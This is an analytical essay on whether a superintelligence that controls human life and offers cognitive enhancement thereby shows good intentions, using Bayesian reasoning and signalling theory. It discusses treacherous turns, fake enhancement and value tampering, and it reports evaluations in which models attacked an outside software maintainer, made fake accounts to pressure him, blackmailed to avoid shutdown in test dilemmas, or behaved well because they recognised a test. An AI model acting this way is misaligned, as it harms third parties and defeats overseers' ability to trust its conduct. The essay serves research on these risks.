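# Judging a superintelligence's offer to enhance human minds as evidence of its intentions

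## The offer and the kinds of AI that might make it

A superintelligence is an artificial mind that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task, from science to persuasion. Writers on the subject have mostly asked whether such a mind would harm people, and how to build one that would not. Suppose a superintelligence comes to exist, people survive under its care, and it offers to make them much more intelligent. A narrower question is then how far the offer would show that it means well.

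Few writers have addressed exactly this question. Most of the material for answering it comes from the theory of honest and dishonest signals, essays on superintelligence and human growth, the philosophy of manipulation, and evidence from medicine and present-day AI.

People could come to depend on a superintelligence without being conquered. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about an early mobile robot, Brad Darrach (1970) reported that AI researchers expected governments to hand economic and military planning to computers gradually, for speed and lower costs. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, told Darrach that nobody could then simply switch the computers off, because shutting down a system that runs a country's whole economy would be like cutting off the country's food. We can call a superintelligence a keeper when humanity's survival and living conditions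 depend on its decisions in this way.

The word "uplift" comes from science fiction. In David Brin's novels, a "patron" species re-engineers an animal species until it can reason like a person, then typically holds it in service for 100,000 years. Here it means a large increase in human cognitive ability, whether through drugs, genes, implants, links to computers or uploading, in which a machine scans and copies the brain and the mind then runs as software. Parity is the point at which enhanced humans can match the AI's thinking well enough to check and oppose it. This is a demanding standard, and it may keep rising, since the AI can go on improving itself while people catch up. Someone could gain a great deal from uplift, such as the ability to learn a new language in a week, and still be far from parity.

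### An example of the offer

The following case and its numbers are invented. A keeper runs the world's farms, hospitals, power grids and armed forces, and people live well under it. It invites adults to volunteer for uplift and accepts 10,000. In the first stage, the volunteers take drugs that improve memory and attention. Two years later they receive gene therapies and brain implants, and two years after that, a permanent link between the implants and outside computers. The last stage is uploading, after which the keeper can speed up and extend each copied mind. Volunteers may stop after any stage. The keeper tells them that its goal is parity and that it wants people to be able to judge its decisions for themselves.

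Many people would have reason to accept such an offer. *AI as IA* (2025), an overview of AI as a means of augmenting human intellect, predicts that the case for fusing humans with machines will probably grow stronger as narrow AI systems overtake people at work and even in personal activities such as moral deliberation. It also warns that devices might not perform as expected, and that an enhancement that really alters how a person thinks may threaten cognitive liberty, roughly a person's control over their own mind.

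Both worries are more serious when the supplier is a keeper. In the example, the keeper designed the drugs and implants, wrote the tests that show whether they work, and owns the computers on which the uploads will run. No unenhanced human understands the technology well enough to inspect it.

### What a keeper might want from people

Whether the offer is good news depends on what lies behind it. ("Wants" carries no claim about consciousness in what follows. It refers to what the AI's choices steer towards.)

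A benevolent keeper wants people to do well by standards they would endorse on reflection. It has a reason to offer uplift, because people who understand more can better work out those standards and tell the keeper where it has gone wrong. It might still withhold the offer because people might not want to change that much, or because the first few to gain great powers might use them against everyone else.

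A manipulative keeper has aims other than people's welfare and treats people well only where this serves those aims. It need not be malicious. The danger Darrach described was a computer that rated its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. If such an AI had complete control over people who depended on it for everything, it would probably have too little to gain from them to bother lying. A manipulative keeper that makes an offer therefore presumably still needs something from people, perhaps consent that would be hard to force or the end of some veto they have kept.

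A superintelligence might also want a good reputation among other AIs. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that it may treat humans well in the hope that its own, more powerful successor will treat it the same way. Van Belle has high confidence in this principle, but grants that the rating is subjective and that no empirical evidence supports it. A superintelligence with only this motive would count as manipulative on the definition above, although people might live happily under it for a very long time. It would treat them well for as long as it worried about its successors.

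The third possibility is a mistaken keeper, which sincerely wants to help but has a wrong idea of what is good for people. It might, for example, mistake calm for happiness and build implants that sharpen reasoning but remove grief and anger. Such a keeper would answer every question about its motives truthfully, and the volunteers would still lose something they had reason to value. People need to know what the enhancement does to distinguish a mistaken keeper from a benevolent one, because both are sincere.

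### Pets, babies and the Culture

Good treatment by a superintelligence in control would fit almost any motive, though people would naturally look at it first. Minsky warned Darrach that people might never recover control from computers once they had lost it, and added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky also expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, so the remark carries little weight as a forecast and is more useful as a description of how people might live. A pet gets food, shelter, medical care and often affection while its owner keeps full control, and farmers provide most of the same things to animals they intend to slaughter.

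*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) builds on this comparison with its "Shepherd Test", which would judge a superintelligent AI by how it treats weaker agents and reasons about them, on the model of humans with their pets, farm animals and laboratory animals. That model is awkward for testing goodwill towards people, because humans both care for animals and exploit them, sometimes the same animal. Van Belle describes a possible motive against uplift. A superintelligence might protect humans as a historical species because they have qualities it could not reproduce. It would then look after people but have good reason not to alter their minds.

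In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, proposed that developers give AI systems a maternal instinct so that they care about humans (Fortune, 2025). He argued that a baby's hold over its mother is the only case he can cite of a less intelligent being influencing a more intelligent one. When he returned to the idea at a Toronto conference in 2026, one of the slides described an AI that wants humans to be happy and "to realize their full but rather limited potential", according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. This description omits that children usually grow up to be their mothers' equals. An AI that fit it could sincerely care about humans without ever aiming to make them its equals. Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), expects a similar result even from AIs that care only slightly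 about people, who would live comfortably but have too few resources to grow to the level of the AIs in charge.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a pet remains unfree even if its owner is kind. He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which draws on the republican tradition in political thought. On this account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people it affects, as they themselves judge them. A government can pass laws without dominating its citizens, because they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. A superintelligence is usually assumed to be able to defeat any attempt to limit its power. People would then have their liberties only with its permission, like a dog whose owner lets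 it roam the house.

Sparrow argues that even an AI that never wanted to interfere with people would dominate them, because it could interfere if it wanted to. Sparrow concedes that this case strains ordinary intuitions about liberty. On this view, only an AI that was incapable of wanting to interfere would not dominate people. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and points out that fixing its motives would also make any error about people's interests permanent.

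Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider building superintelligence. That advice comes too late for people who already live under a keeper, but the argument is still useful. If freedom requires the power to contest decisions, then a keeper that cares about people's freedom has a reason to give them that power, and uplift to parity would be one way to do it. Sparrow does not take this last step, and it has a gap, because the keeper can halt the programme at any time before the volunteers reach parity. The earlier stages therefore make them cleverer but no less dominated.

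Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, discusses human growth in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), an essay on Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Superintelligent machines called Minds hold together the Culture, a rich and mostly happy society. Its human citizens have re-engineered bodies, glands that release drugs on command, and about four hundred years of perfect health, after which they choose to die. When they want something, they ask a Mind how to get it. Yudkowsky complains that they do not seem to get any smarter in all that time. It seems obvious to him that they ought to grow into Minds themselves, at a "eudaimonic rate of intelligence increase", his term for a pace that suits a good life.

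Uplift would answer that complaint, though it is not the main one in the essay. Yudkowsky objects more strongly to the presence of the Minds, which take over the role of main character in the story of intelligent life. He would rather see existing humans grow up first, with no higher beings alongside them, and then decide what other minds to create. A keeper that offers uplift is already present, so this objection would apply at least until people became its equals. The Culture is fictional and so isn't evidence of how real AIs would behave, but it does show that a reader can believe in machines that mean well, run everything and leave people's minds much as they found them.

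One reader of the essay pointed out that the right pace of growth differs from person to person, and that somebody will always want to go as fast as possible. The first human to equal the AI could then make everyone else's efforts as superfluous as the AI would have. Parity for one volunteer out of 10,000 is therefore not parity for humanity, and a benevolent keeper might slow the fastest volunteers down for the sake of the rest. Another reader argued that the Culture's humans need the Minds to protect them from other humans who would try to conquer them. If that is right, a keeper could withhold uplift out of concern for people, and not offering it would be weak evidence of bad intentions.

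### Why uplift might mean more than comfort

Intelligence is nonetheless an odd thing for a keeper to give people. Food and medicine leave them about as dependent as before. Greater intelligence could let them notice flaws in the keeper's explanations, work out its goals, and build something it does not control. Human masters have understood this difference. Slaveholders in the American South fed and housed the people they enslaved, but several Southern states made it a crime to teach them to read.

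The best reason for treating uplift as a sign of goodwill is that the offer may be a costly signal, an act that is evidence of honesty because a dishonest sender would lose more by it than it gains. A manipulative keeper puts its own aims at risk when it makes people able to check it, while a benevolent keeper loses little that it cares about and may gain a useful critic.

The argument works only when uplift brings the weaker party close to parity with the stronger. People breed and train sheepdogs to be clever because clever dogs are more useful, and they don't fear that the dogs will revolt. Brin's patrons likewise gain status and servants from the species they raise. In the example, the first-stage memory drugs might make the volunteers better workers for the keeper without otherwise changing the balance of power between them. The argument also doesn't apply to a mistaken keeper, which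 has no hidden aims to protect and would make the offer as readily as a benevolent one.

The offer could also be false, in which case a manipulative keeper might risk very little by making it. Hollow uplift is an enhancement that feels or looks like greater ability but gives people no independent power to think or act. Value tampering is when someone else changes what a person cares about without that person's informed consent. After it, volunteers who could oppose the keeper might no longer want to. Uploads could be as clever as the keeper promised and still run on its hardware, where it can pause, copy or edit them.

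Anyone who has to answer the keeper should first ask how much, if at all, an offer of this kind ought to change their mind. That depends on how much likelier a benevolent keeper is to make it than another kind. They should then consider when a sacrifice distinguishes honest senders from dishonest ones, and what a superintelligence would really give up by enhancing humans. Next, they should check whether the enhancement is real, then whether it has altered the volunteers' values, and then who controls the uploads. The order matters because volunteers whose new powers are not real cannot judge whether their values have shifted, and volunteers whose values have shifted may not mind who owns the machine. Finally, they should consider what people should ask for before accepting, and which terms would be too damaging for a manipulative keeper to grant.

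## How much an offer should change one's mind

An offer of uplift is good news to the extent that a benevolent keeper is likelier to make it than a manipulative one. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a degree of belief, turns this into arithmetic. In its odds form, the rule takes the odds on a claim before the evidence arrives and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For the offer, this gives:

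odds after the offer = odds before the offer × (chance that a benevolent keeper makes the offer ÷ chance that a manipulative keeper makes it)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, and a ratio below 1 makes the offer bad news.

### A worked example

The probabilities for keepers in this section are illustrative. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that their keeper is benevolent and an 80% chance that it is manipulative, leaving mistaken keepers aside for now, their odds on benevolence are 1 to 4. They also think a benevolent keeper would offer uplift with probability 0.6 and a manipulative one with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2, so an offer moves the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of about 33%.

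The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 imaginary keepers. Twenty are benevolent, and 12 of those make the offer. Eighty are manipulative, and 24 of those make it. So 12 of the 36 keepers who make the offer, or a third, are benevolent. If manipulative keepers imitate benevolent ones more often and make the offer with probability 0.55, then 44 of them make it, and only 12 of the 56 keepers who make the offer are benevolent. The offer then raises the probability that the keeper is benevolent from 20% to just 21%.

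The absence of an offer is also evidence. With the first pair of numbers, 8 benevolent keepers and 56 manipulative ones make no offer, so silence lowers the probability of benevolence from 20% to 12.5%. Anyone who would be reassured by an offer therefore has to be somewhat worried by its absence. The two effects balance, because the 36 cases with an offer, at 33%, and the 64 without one, at 12.5%, average out to the original 20%.

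| Assumption (illustrative) | Benevolent keeper offers | Manipulative keeper offers | Belief after an offer | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% | 12.5% |
| Manipulative keepers often imitate | 0.6 | 0.55 | 21% | 18% |
| Manipulative keepers rarely bother | 0.6 | 0.05 | 75% | 10% |
| Benevolent keepers usually hold back | 0.2 | 0.3 | 14% | 22% |

In the last row, the offer counts against the keeper and silence counts in its favour. The arithmetic allows this. Whether an offer counts in the keeper's favour depends on how benevolent and manipulative minds would behave, which the rest of this section discusses.

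The 20% should reflect how the AI's developers trained it and how it has treated people since it took charge. Someone who has already counted years of good treatment in the 20% can't count them again when the offer arrives. Raising 20% to 90% would take a likelihood ratio of 36, so if benevolent keepers make the offer with probability 0.6, manipulative ones could make it no more than one time in 60. A bare offer is unlikely to be that hard to imitate, although an offer on strict terms might be.

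When a keeper repeats the same offer, the repeats probably add little evidence. A manipulative keeper that has decided to pretend will presumably go on pretending, so once it has made the first offer, it is nearly certain to make the next four. Those four have a likelihood ratio close to 1. If the first offer doubles the odds, belief rises from 20% to 33% and should stay near 33% after all five. Counting each offer as a fresh doubling would raise it to 89%.

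If a mistaken keeper is as likely as a benevolent one to make the offer, the offer is evidence only about the keeper's honesty. Suppose the starting beliefs are 20% benevolent, 20% mistaken and 60% manipulative, and that benevolent and mistaken keepers are each twice as likely as a manipulative one to make the offer. After an offer, the chance that the keeper is sincere, whether benevolent or mistaken, rises from 40% to 57%. Benevolent and mistaken keepers remain equally likely, at about 29% each.

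### Why a benevolent keeper might not offer

The figure of 0.6 assumes that most benevolent keepers would make the offer. Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt this in "Devil's Offers" (December 2008), where he argues that giving people powers beyond their own does not always help them.

Yudkowsky's example is John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, set in a society whose superintelligent machines will help an adult do anything peaceful. On the day the hero comes of age, his father warns him that he will command godlike powers with the passions of an ordinary man. In one rash moment he could delete his own judgement, and the law would then forbid anyone to restore it against his will. MinibearRex (2013), in a rerun of *Devil's Offers*, describes the danger as a life in which a single failure of resolve can end in permanent addiction or a bad edit of one's own brain. Yudkowsky objects that the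 machines create most of this danger by being so helpful, and that people would face much less risk if they had only themselves to fear.

Yudkowsky would rather people grew into the power to alter their own minds. If people who wanted to rewire their brains had to study neuroscience until they could do it themselves, the difficulty would act as a natural limit, and by the time they were clever enough to do it, they might also be clever enough to decide against it. He thinks people should get less help the more dangerous the act is. He finds withholding help easier to justify than forbidding people to use abilities they have acquired on their own. He used to believe that a benevolent superintelligence would offer people lots of options, and he admits that he believed it partly because it was easy to defend in public. He later came to think that human choice is too fragile for that.

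How strongly this counts against an offer of uplift depends on which enhancement is offered. The essay is mostly about temptation and self-editing, and Yudkowsky elsewhere wants people to become more intelligent. He objects to their receiving the power as a gift from above before they are ready for it. On that view, a benevolent keeper might teach people how their brains work, or give them a drug that modestly improves memory, and still refuse to upload them into a form that anyone with access can edit. In the staged programme described earlier, a benevolent keeper should therefore be more likely to offer the drugs than the last stage. A keeper that offered everyone the whole programme at once would look less benevolent by Yudkowsky's standards than one that started small.

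One reply is that greater intelligence differs somewhat from the other powers in Wright's novel, because it may also improve a person's judgement about how to use them. People who understood addiction and persuasion better could be harder to tempt. But intelligence can also make someone better at defending a decision they have already made for bad reasons, so it would be rash to assume that wisdom would improve as quickly as memory and speed.

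If a kind superintelligence may withhold enhancement for people's own good, an unkind one can give the same explanation. Yudkowsky does not discuss how to tell them apart, but his distinction between declining to give people a power and forbidding them to acquire it suggests one way. A superintelligence that worries about giving people abilities too early has no obvious reason to close human neuroscience laboratories. It might restrict a few dangerous experiments, but if it stops people from learning anything they could use to make themselves smarter, "Devil's Offers" does very little to justify this.

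### What silence would show

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that silence should count heavily against a sender. In the standard case, a seller knows a product's quality, can prove it to buyers at no cost, and can stay silent but cannot lie. Buyers know that the seller is in this position.

Suppose ten sellers have products of quality 1 to 10. If nobody proves their product's quality, buyers will pay for the average, which is 5.5. Sellers with products of quality 6 or more therefore do better by proving it. Buyers then work out that the remaining products are of quality 1 to 5, averaging 3, so the sellers at 4 and 5 prove their quality too. The remaining average falls to 2, so the seller at 3 does the same, followed by the seller at 2. Only the seller at 1 has nothing to gain from proving quality, so buyers can infer that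 a seller who stays silent has the worst product.

This reasoning does not carry over to keepers, because several of its assumptions fail. If they held, a benevolent keeper could prove its goodwill by offering uplift, so we could conclude that a keeper that made no offer was manipulative.

The most important condition is that the seller cannot lie. A certificate of quality is proof because a bad product can't have one. An offer of uplift is only a promise, which a manipulative keeper could break, and unenhanced people can't inspect the technology to see whether it is real. Giving proof must also have little downside. If Yudkowsky is right, the offer itself may harm the people who receive it, and a benevolent keeper could reasonably prefer being distrusted to doing that harm. The seller must also gain from being believed, but a keeper with complete control might gain very little from people's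 trust. Finally, buyers must know that the seller has the proof, and people under a keeper may not know whether it has worked out how to enhance a human brain safely. If it hasn't, its silence shows only that it is not ready.

This leaves the much weaker conclusion that silence is mildly bad news if benevolent keepers usually make the offer. The economists' reasoning would have more force if people asked the keeper why it has not offered uplift, because that request is closer to what the economists assume. A benevolent keeper would lose almost nothing by answering honestly, and the answer is unlikely to hurt anyone unless it contains dangerous knowledge. A keeper that refuses to discuss the subject year after year therefore gives people more reason to lose confidence than one that never raised it. An answer could be a lie, but people could check parts of it, such as a claim that implants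 cause seizures in mice.

### Whether a manipulative keeper would bother to pretend

The other input is the chance that a manipulative keeper would make the offer, which depends on whether the keeper still needs anything from people.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes what he calls the treacherous turn. An AI with aims that conflict with people's would have good reason to cooperate while it was weak, since people would correct it or shut it down if it misbehaved. Once it was strong enough to win, it would act on its real aims without warning. Such an AI, if it understood its position, would behave better as it became more intelligent, until it no longer had to. People would therefore see a long and improving record of good conduct from a patient hostile AI as well as from a benevolent one.

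A keeper that people depend on may still need them, so their dependence does not show that it has passed this point. It might run the farms and hospitals while humans still guard a few of its data centres or hold a legal veto over its access to new hardware. A manipulative keeper in that position has an obvious use for goodwill, and offering people greater intelligence is an attractive way to get it, so the figure of 0.55 may even be too low.

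A dominant keeper has complete control and needs nothing from anybody. If it would gain too little from people to bother lying to them, as suggested earlier, then its offer to enhance their minds must be sincere.

Learning whether the keeper still needs people would greatly affect how much the offer should change someone's mind. Suppose half of all manipulative keepers still need people and make the offer with probability 0.55, while the other half are dominant and make it with probability 0.05. The average is 0.3, the figure from the first worked example. If the keeper still needs people, the offer raises the probability that it is benevolent from 20% to 21%. If it is dominant, the offer raises that probability from 20% to 75%, assuming benevolent keepers are as likely as manipulative ones to be dominant and are no less likely to make the offer when they are.

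A dominant keeper might still have a reason to pretend, because it can't be certain that it is dominant. Its makers might have put it in a simulation to see what it did with power, or there might be a shutdown mechanism that it has never found. Suppose the pretence uses a millionth of everything it has, and it sees one chance in ten thousand that hidden testers will destroy it for treating people badly. Its expected loss from dropping the pretence is then a hundred times what it gives up by pretending. A cautious AI could go on behaving well for a very long time for this reason.

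A superintelligence might also treat people well to avoid resistance, since even people who are sure to lose can wreck equipment and refuse to work. This motive explains kindness better than it explains enhancement. Food, entertainment and medicine would keep most people quiet without making them better at resisting. A superintelligence would offer enhancement to keep the peace only if the enhancement didn't really make people more capable, or came with changes that made them more docile. The offer would then be a way to get people to undergo the procedure voluntarily.

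It might also care what other powerful agents think. Van Belle suggests that a superintelligence could treat humans well to set an example for its own successor, and a keeper that expected to trade with other AIs might want a reputation for treating weaker parties decently. Those observers would be much harder to fool than people are, so the keeper might have to provide real benefits rather than a convincing fake. Still, it isn't clear why the observers would insist on uplift, when comfortable and well-treated humans might satisfy them.

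These reasons refute the claim that a dominant keeper would never pretend, but they don't show that it would pretend often. The motives based on resistance and reputation also fit kindness that takes little effort better than they fit uplift. If these reasons raise the chance of an insincere offer from 0.05 to 0.2, the offer would still be useful evidence, but it would raise someone's confidence from 20% to 43% instead of 75%.

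A keeper's suspicion that it is being tested more easily explains why it would make the offer than why it would carry it out. A dominant keeper gives up almost nothing by making an offer. Taking people all the way to parity would end its dominance, and a manipulative keeper would do that only if it were very worried about hidden testers.

People would also have trouble knowing whether a superintelligence needed their consent. One that did would want them to believe it could force them, because they would then conclude that it had no motive to lie. The claim "I could have forced you" is therefore not much reassurance unless people can verify it themselves.

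### Whether good conduct in tests predicts conduct elsewhere

Present-day AI systems provide some evidence about whether an AI that behaves well when people are checking also behaves well at other times, though these systems are not keepers. An offer of uplift is somewhat like a test, because the keeper knows people will judge it.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports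 unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately ran the exercise with open internet access and some safety filters switched off to find out what the models could do. Anthropic says internet access was standard in UK AISI's cyber testing at the time but no longer is.

The follow-up experiments bear more directly on a keeper's promises. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with simulated tools, so that nothing the model did could reach the real internet. They edited the summary of earlier work the model relied on, adding increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. For each version, they let the model continue its task and separately asked it about the maintainer. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered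 that an attack would be harmful and outside its instructions, but even with 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked frequently in situations where they said this would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models rather than six showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Even so, the result is a reason not to trust a keeper's answers about what it would do. Mythos 5 could answer a direct question correctly and then fail to act on that answer during a long task, without planning to deceive anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its safety training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to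 questions, but they lacked the information about its training needed to confirm this.

The models' suspicions about their surroundings had opposite effects. Mythos 5 often claimed, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated, and used this to justify continuing. Models that suspected a test of their alignment, meaning whether they would respect the limits people had set, generally held back. This matters for the dominant keeper that might behave well because it suspects a test, since doubting whether people are real could make an AI more or less careful with them, depending on whether it thinks anyone who would mind is watching.

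Good results are also hard to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, and three later Anthropic models did so in 1% or less. But the later models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised it in only 2% of samples. The improvement could come from better values or from recognizing tests more often, and the researchers say they can't confidently attribute it to better values.

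A model can also seem better behaved than its predecessor in one test but not in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is hard or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, the order was reversed, with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The two tests differ in many ways. GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89% of the simulated exercises that its tools were returning fabricated results, so the 32% may not show how it would act on the real internet. Still, nobody could have predicted that figure from its score of zero in OpenAI's test.

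Newer systems seem to be making the problem worse. The system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 describes more signs that the model recognised evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had shown. The two models had similar results on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads the similar results as a sign that developers are losing ground, because tests should become more misleading as models improve. That goes a little further than the card's findings, but it is a reasonable worry.

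Reading what a model writes while it works is a partial remedy, since its written reasoning may mention that it suspects a test. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers are concerned this remedy is weakening, because models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working more on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. People under a keeper would want similar methods, but they'd have to trust tools that the keeper understood better than they did.

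Other evidence is more encouraging. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models in scenarios that the models could not reliably tell apart from real use, and found no confirmed case of sabotage. A model's good conduct in a test is much better evidence if the model can't recognise the test. But UK AISI adds that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its methods might not catch this. Such behaviour would be a treacherous turn on a much smaller scale. In a later round of testing, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but UK AISI could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had changed their behaviour.

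A badly motivated AI is more likely to pass a test that it recognises, and Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the evidence from a pass. Suppose a well-motivated AI passes some test 95% of the time. If a badly motivated one that doesn't recognise the test passes 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 2.4. If it recognises the test and therefore passes 90% of the time, the ratio drops to about 1.06, and a pass is almost no evidence of good motives. A superintelligence could presumably recognise nearly any test people devised. These findings come from particular models, mostly in cybersecurity exercises, and can't establish the probabilities for a keeper, but they suggest that people should be slow to extrapolate from the keeper behaviour they have observed most closely.

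### Words that come from training

Developers can also teach an AI to talk about human growth. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, which explains how the company wants them to act and why, includes the hope that Claude will help people be smarter and saner by their own lights. A superintelligence descended from a model with that training might well speak warmly of strengthening human thought, whatever its aims had become.

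Suppose such training raises the chance of an offer to 0.9 for a benevolent keeper and 0.8 for a manipulative one. An offer then raises someone's confidence that the keeper is benevolent from 20% to only 22%. Silence lowers that confidence to 11%. It is slightly stronger evidence than in the first example because a keeper that never mentions uplift after this training has departed from what its developers taught it.

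How much the AI's words count as evidence depends on whether training changes only what an AI says or also how it behaves. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Teaching Claude Why*, testing older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could do something wrong, such as blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on similar dilemmas in which the AI did the right thing reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

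Training directly on test-like cases did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training was broader. Kutasov and colleagues improved a model's own conduct more by training it to give thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. The model matched the best results on the blackmail-style tests with a small fraction of the training data, and it did better on the wider audit.

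The results for the constitution are also mixed. Training on documents about it, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model could memorise such a document without adopting its values. They found that models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests that they were not simply reciting it. But the models' answers about what Claude believed differed somewhat from their answers about what they themselves believed, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

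So training of this kind can be a reason for hope about a keeper, but people should count it in their starting estimate. If they have good evidence that the training changed how the AI behaves, they might start at 40% instead of 20%. They should then expect the keeper to talk about making people wiser, and shouldn't raise their estimate much when it does. They would learn more from how it acts in situations its training didn't prepare it for, such as when an enhanced volunteer finds a serious mistake in its plans.

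## When a cost separates honest senders from dishonest ones

A superintelligence can promise to make people as clever as itself without giving anything up, whether the promise is true or false. Economists call such a message cheap talk.

Cheap talk can still be useful when both sides want the same thing. If a passenger tells a driver that the bridge ahead has collapsed, the driver should listen, because both want to avoid ending up in the river. When interests only partly agree, the listener can learn less. Suppose a financial adviser wants a client to invest slightly more than would be best for the client. The client can believe the adviser about whether to invest a lot or a little, but not about the exact sum, which the adviser has a reason to inflate. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such cases mathematically. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, credits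 them with showing that communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

This result is little help with a keeper, because people are trying to find out how close its interests are to theirs. A manipulative keeper could make the same promise as a benevolent one, in the same words, but only the benevolent keeper's promise would deserve belief.

Even a sincere message may predict very little about what its sender will do. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, gives the example of AI companies that publish ethical principles. The people who write the principles may believe in them, and the company may still do whatever its market rewards. Something similar can happen within one AI system, as when Claude Mythos 5 answered that an attack would be harmful and then attacked anyway.

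When a human makes an offer, a long, careful plan is somewhat better evidence of good intentions than a bare promise, since a good plan takes weeks to write and a fraud might not bother. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that AI weakens this kind of evidence, because an AI system can produce work that only looks competent with little effort, leaving the user to check it. A superintelligence could write a thousand-page safety analysis in seconds, whatever its aims. To learn about those aims, people need to see it do something that would require a dishonest superintelligence to give up more than an honest one would.

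### Spence's job applicants

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out how an act can carry information that words can't. An employer doesn't know how productive an applicant will be and may not find out until long after hiring them. Any applicant can claim to be a good worker, so the employer looks at their education instead.

In Spence's example, some applicants will produce work worth 1 to the employer and others will produce work worth 2. A unit of education, counting both money and effort, costs a less productive applicant 1 and a more productive applicant 0.5. Education in this example does not make anyone more productive.

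Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education is one of the more productive applicants, and they pay those people 2 and everyone else 1. Applicants will choose either zero or 1.5 units, because any other amount would mean extra study for no extra pay. Getting 1.5 units costs a less productive applicant 1.5, which leaves 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without studying. A more productive applicant gets the same education for 0.75 and is left with 1.25, so studying is worthwhile. Only the more productive applicants study, the employers find that their belief was right, and the arrangement can last.

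Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. If employers asked for less than 1, the less productive applicants would study too, and if they asked for more than 2, nobody would.

This is a separating outcome, in which different kinds of sender act differently and the receiver can tell them apart. In a pooling outcome, all kinds of sender act alike and the receiver learns nothing. Spence shows that the same applicants, with the same costs, can end up in either. Suppose half the applicants are more productive and half are less, and employers pay 1.5, the average, to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. A less productive applicant who studies now nets 1.1 rather than 1, so everyone studies. Everyone bears the cost of studying, but employers can't use the certificate to tell applicants apart. People who saw a keeper make a real sacrifice could likewise learn nothing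 from it if every kind of keeper would have made it.

Separation can also fail when the available signals are all too small or too large. If applicants could buy only one unit of education or three, one unit would be too little to deter the less productive, and three wouldn't be worth it even for the more productive. An uplift programme whose only options were memory drugs and full uploading might have the same problem, because any keeper might hand out the drugs and even a benevolent one might refuse to upload people.

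### The condition for a keeper

By Spence's reasoning, uplift separates benevolent keepers from manipulative ones under two conditions. The benevolent keeper's cost of providing uplift must be less than its own gain from being trusted, and the manipulative keeper's cost must be more than its own gain.

In the following illustrative case, trust is worth 10 to each keeper. Real uplift costs the benevolent keeper 4 and the manipulative one 15.

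| Case (illustrative) | Benevolent keeper's net gain | Manipulative keeper's net gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real uplift | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 15 = −5 | Separating |
| A fake that people can't detect | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Pooling |
| Real uplift, with trust worth 100 to the manipulative keeper | 10 − 4 = 6 | 100 − 15 = 85 | Pooling |

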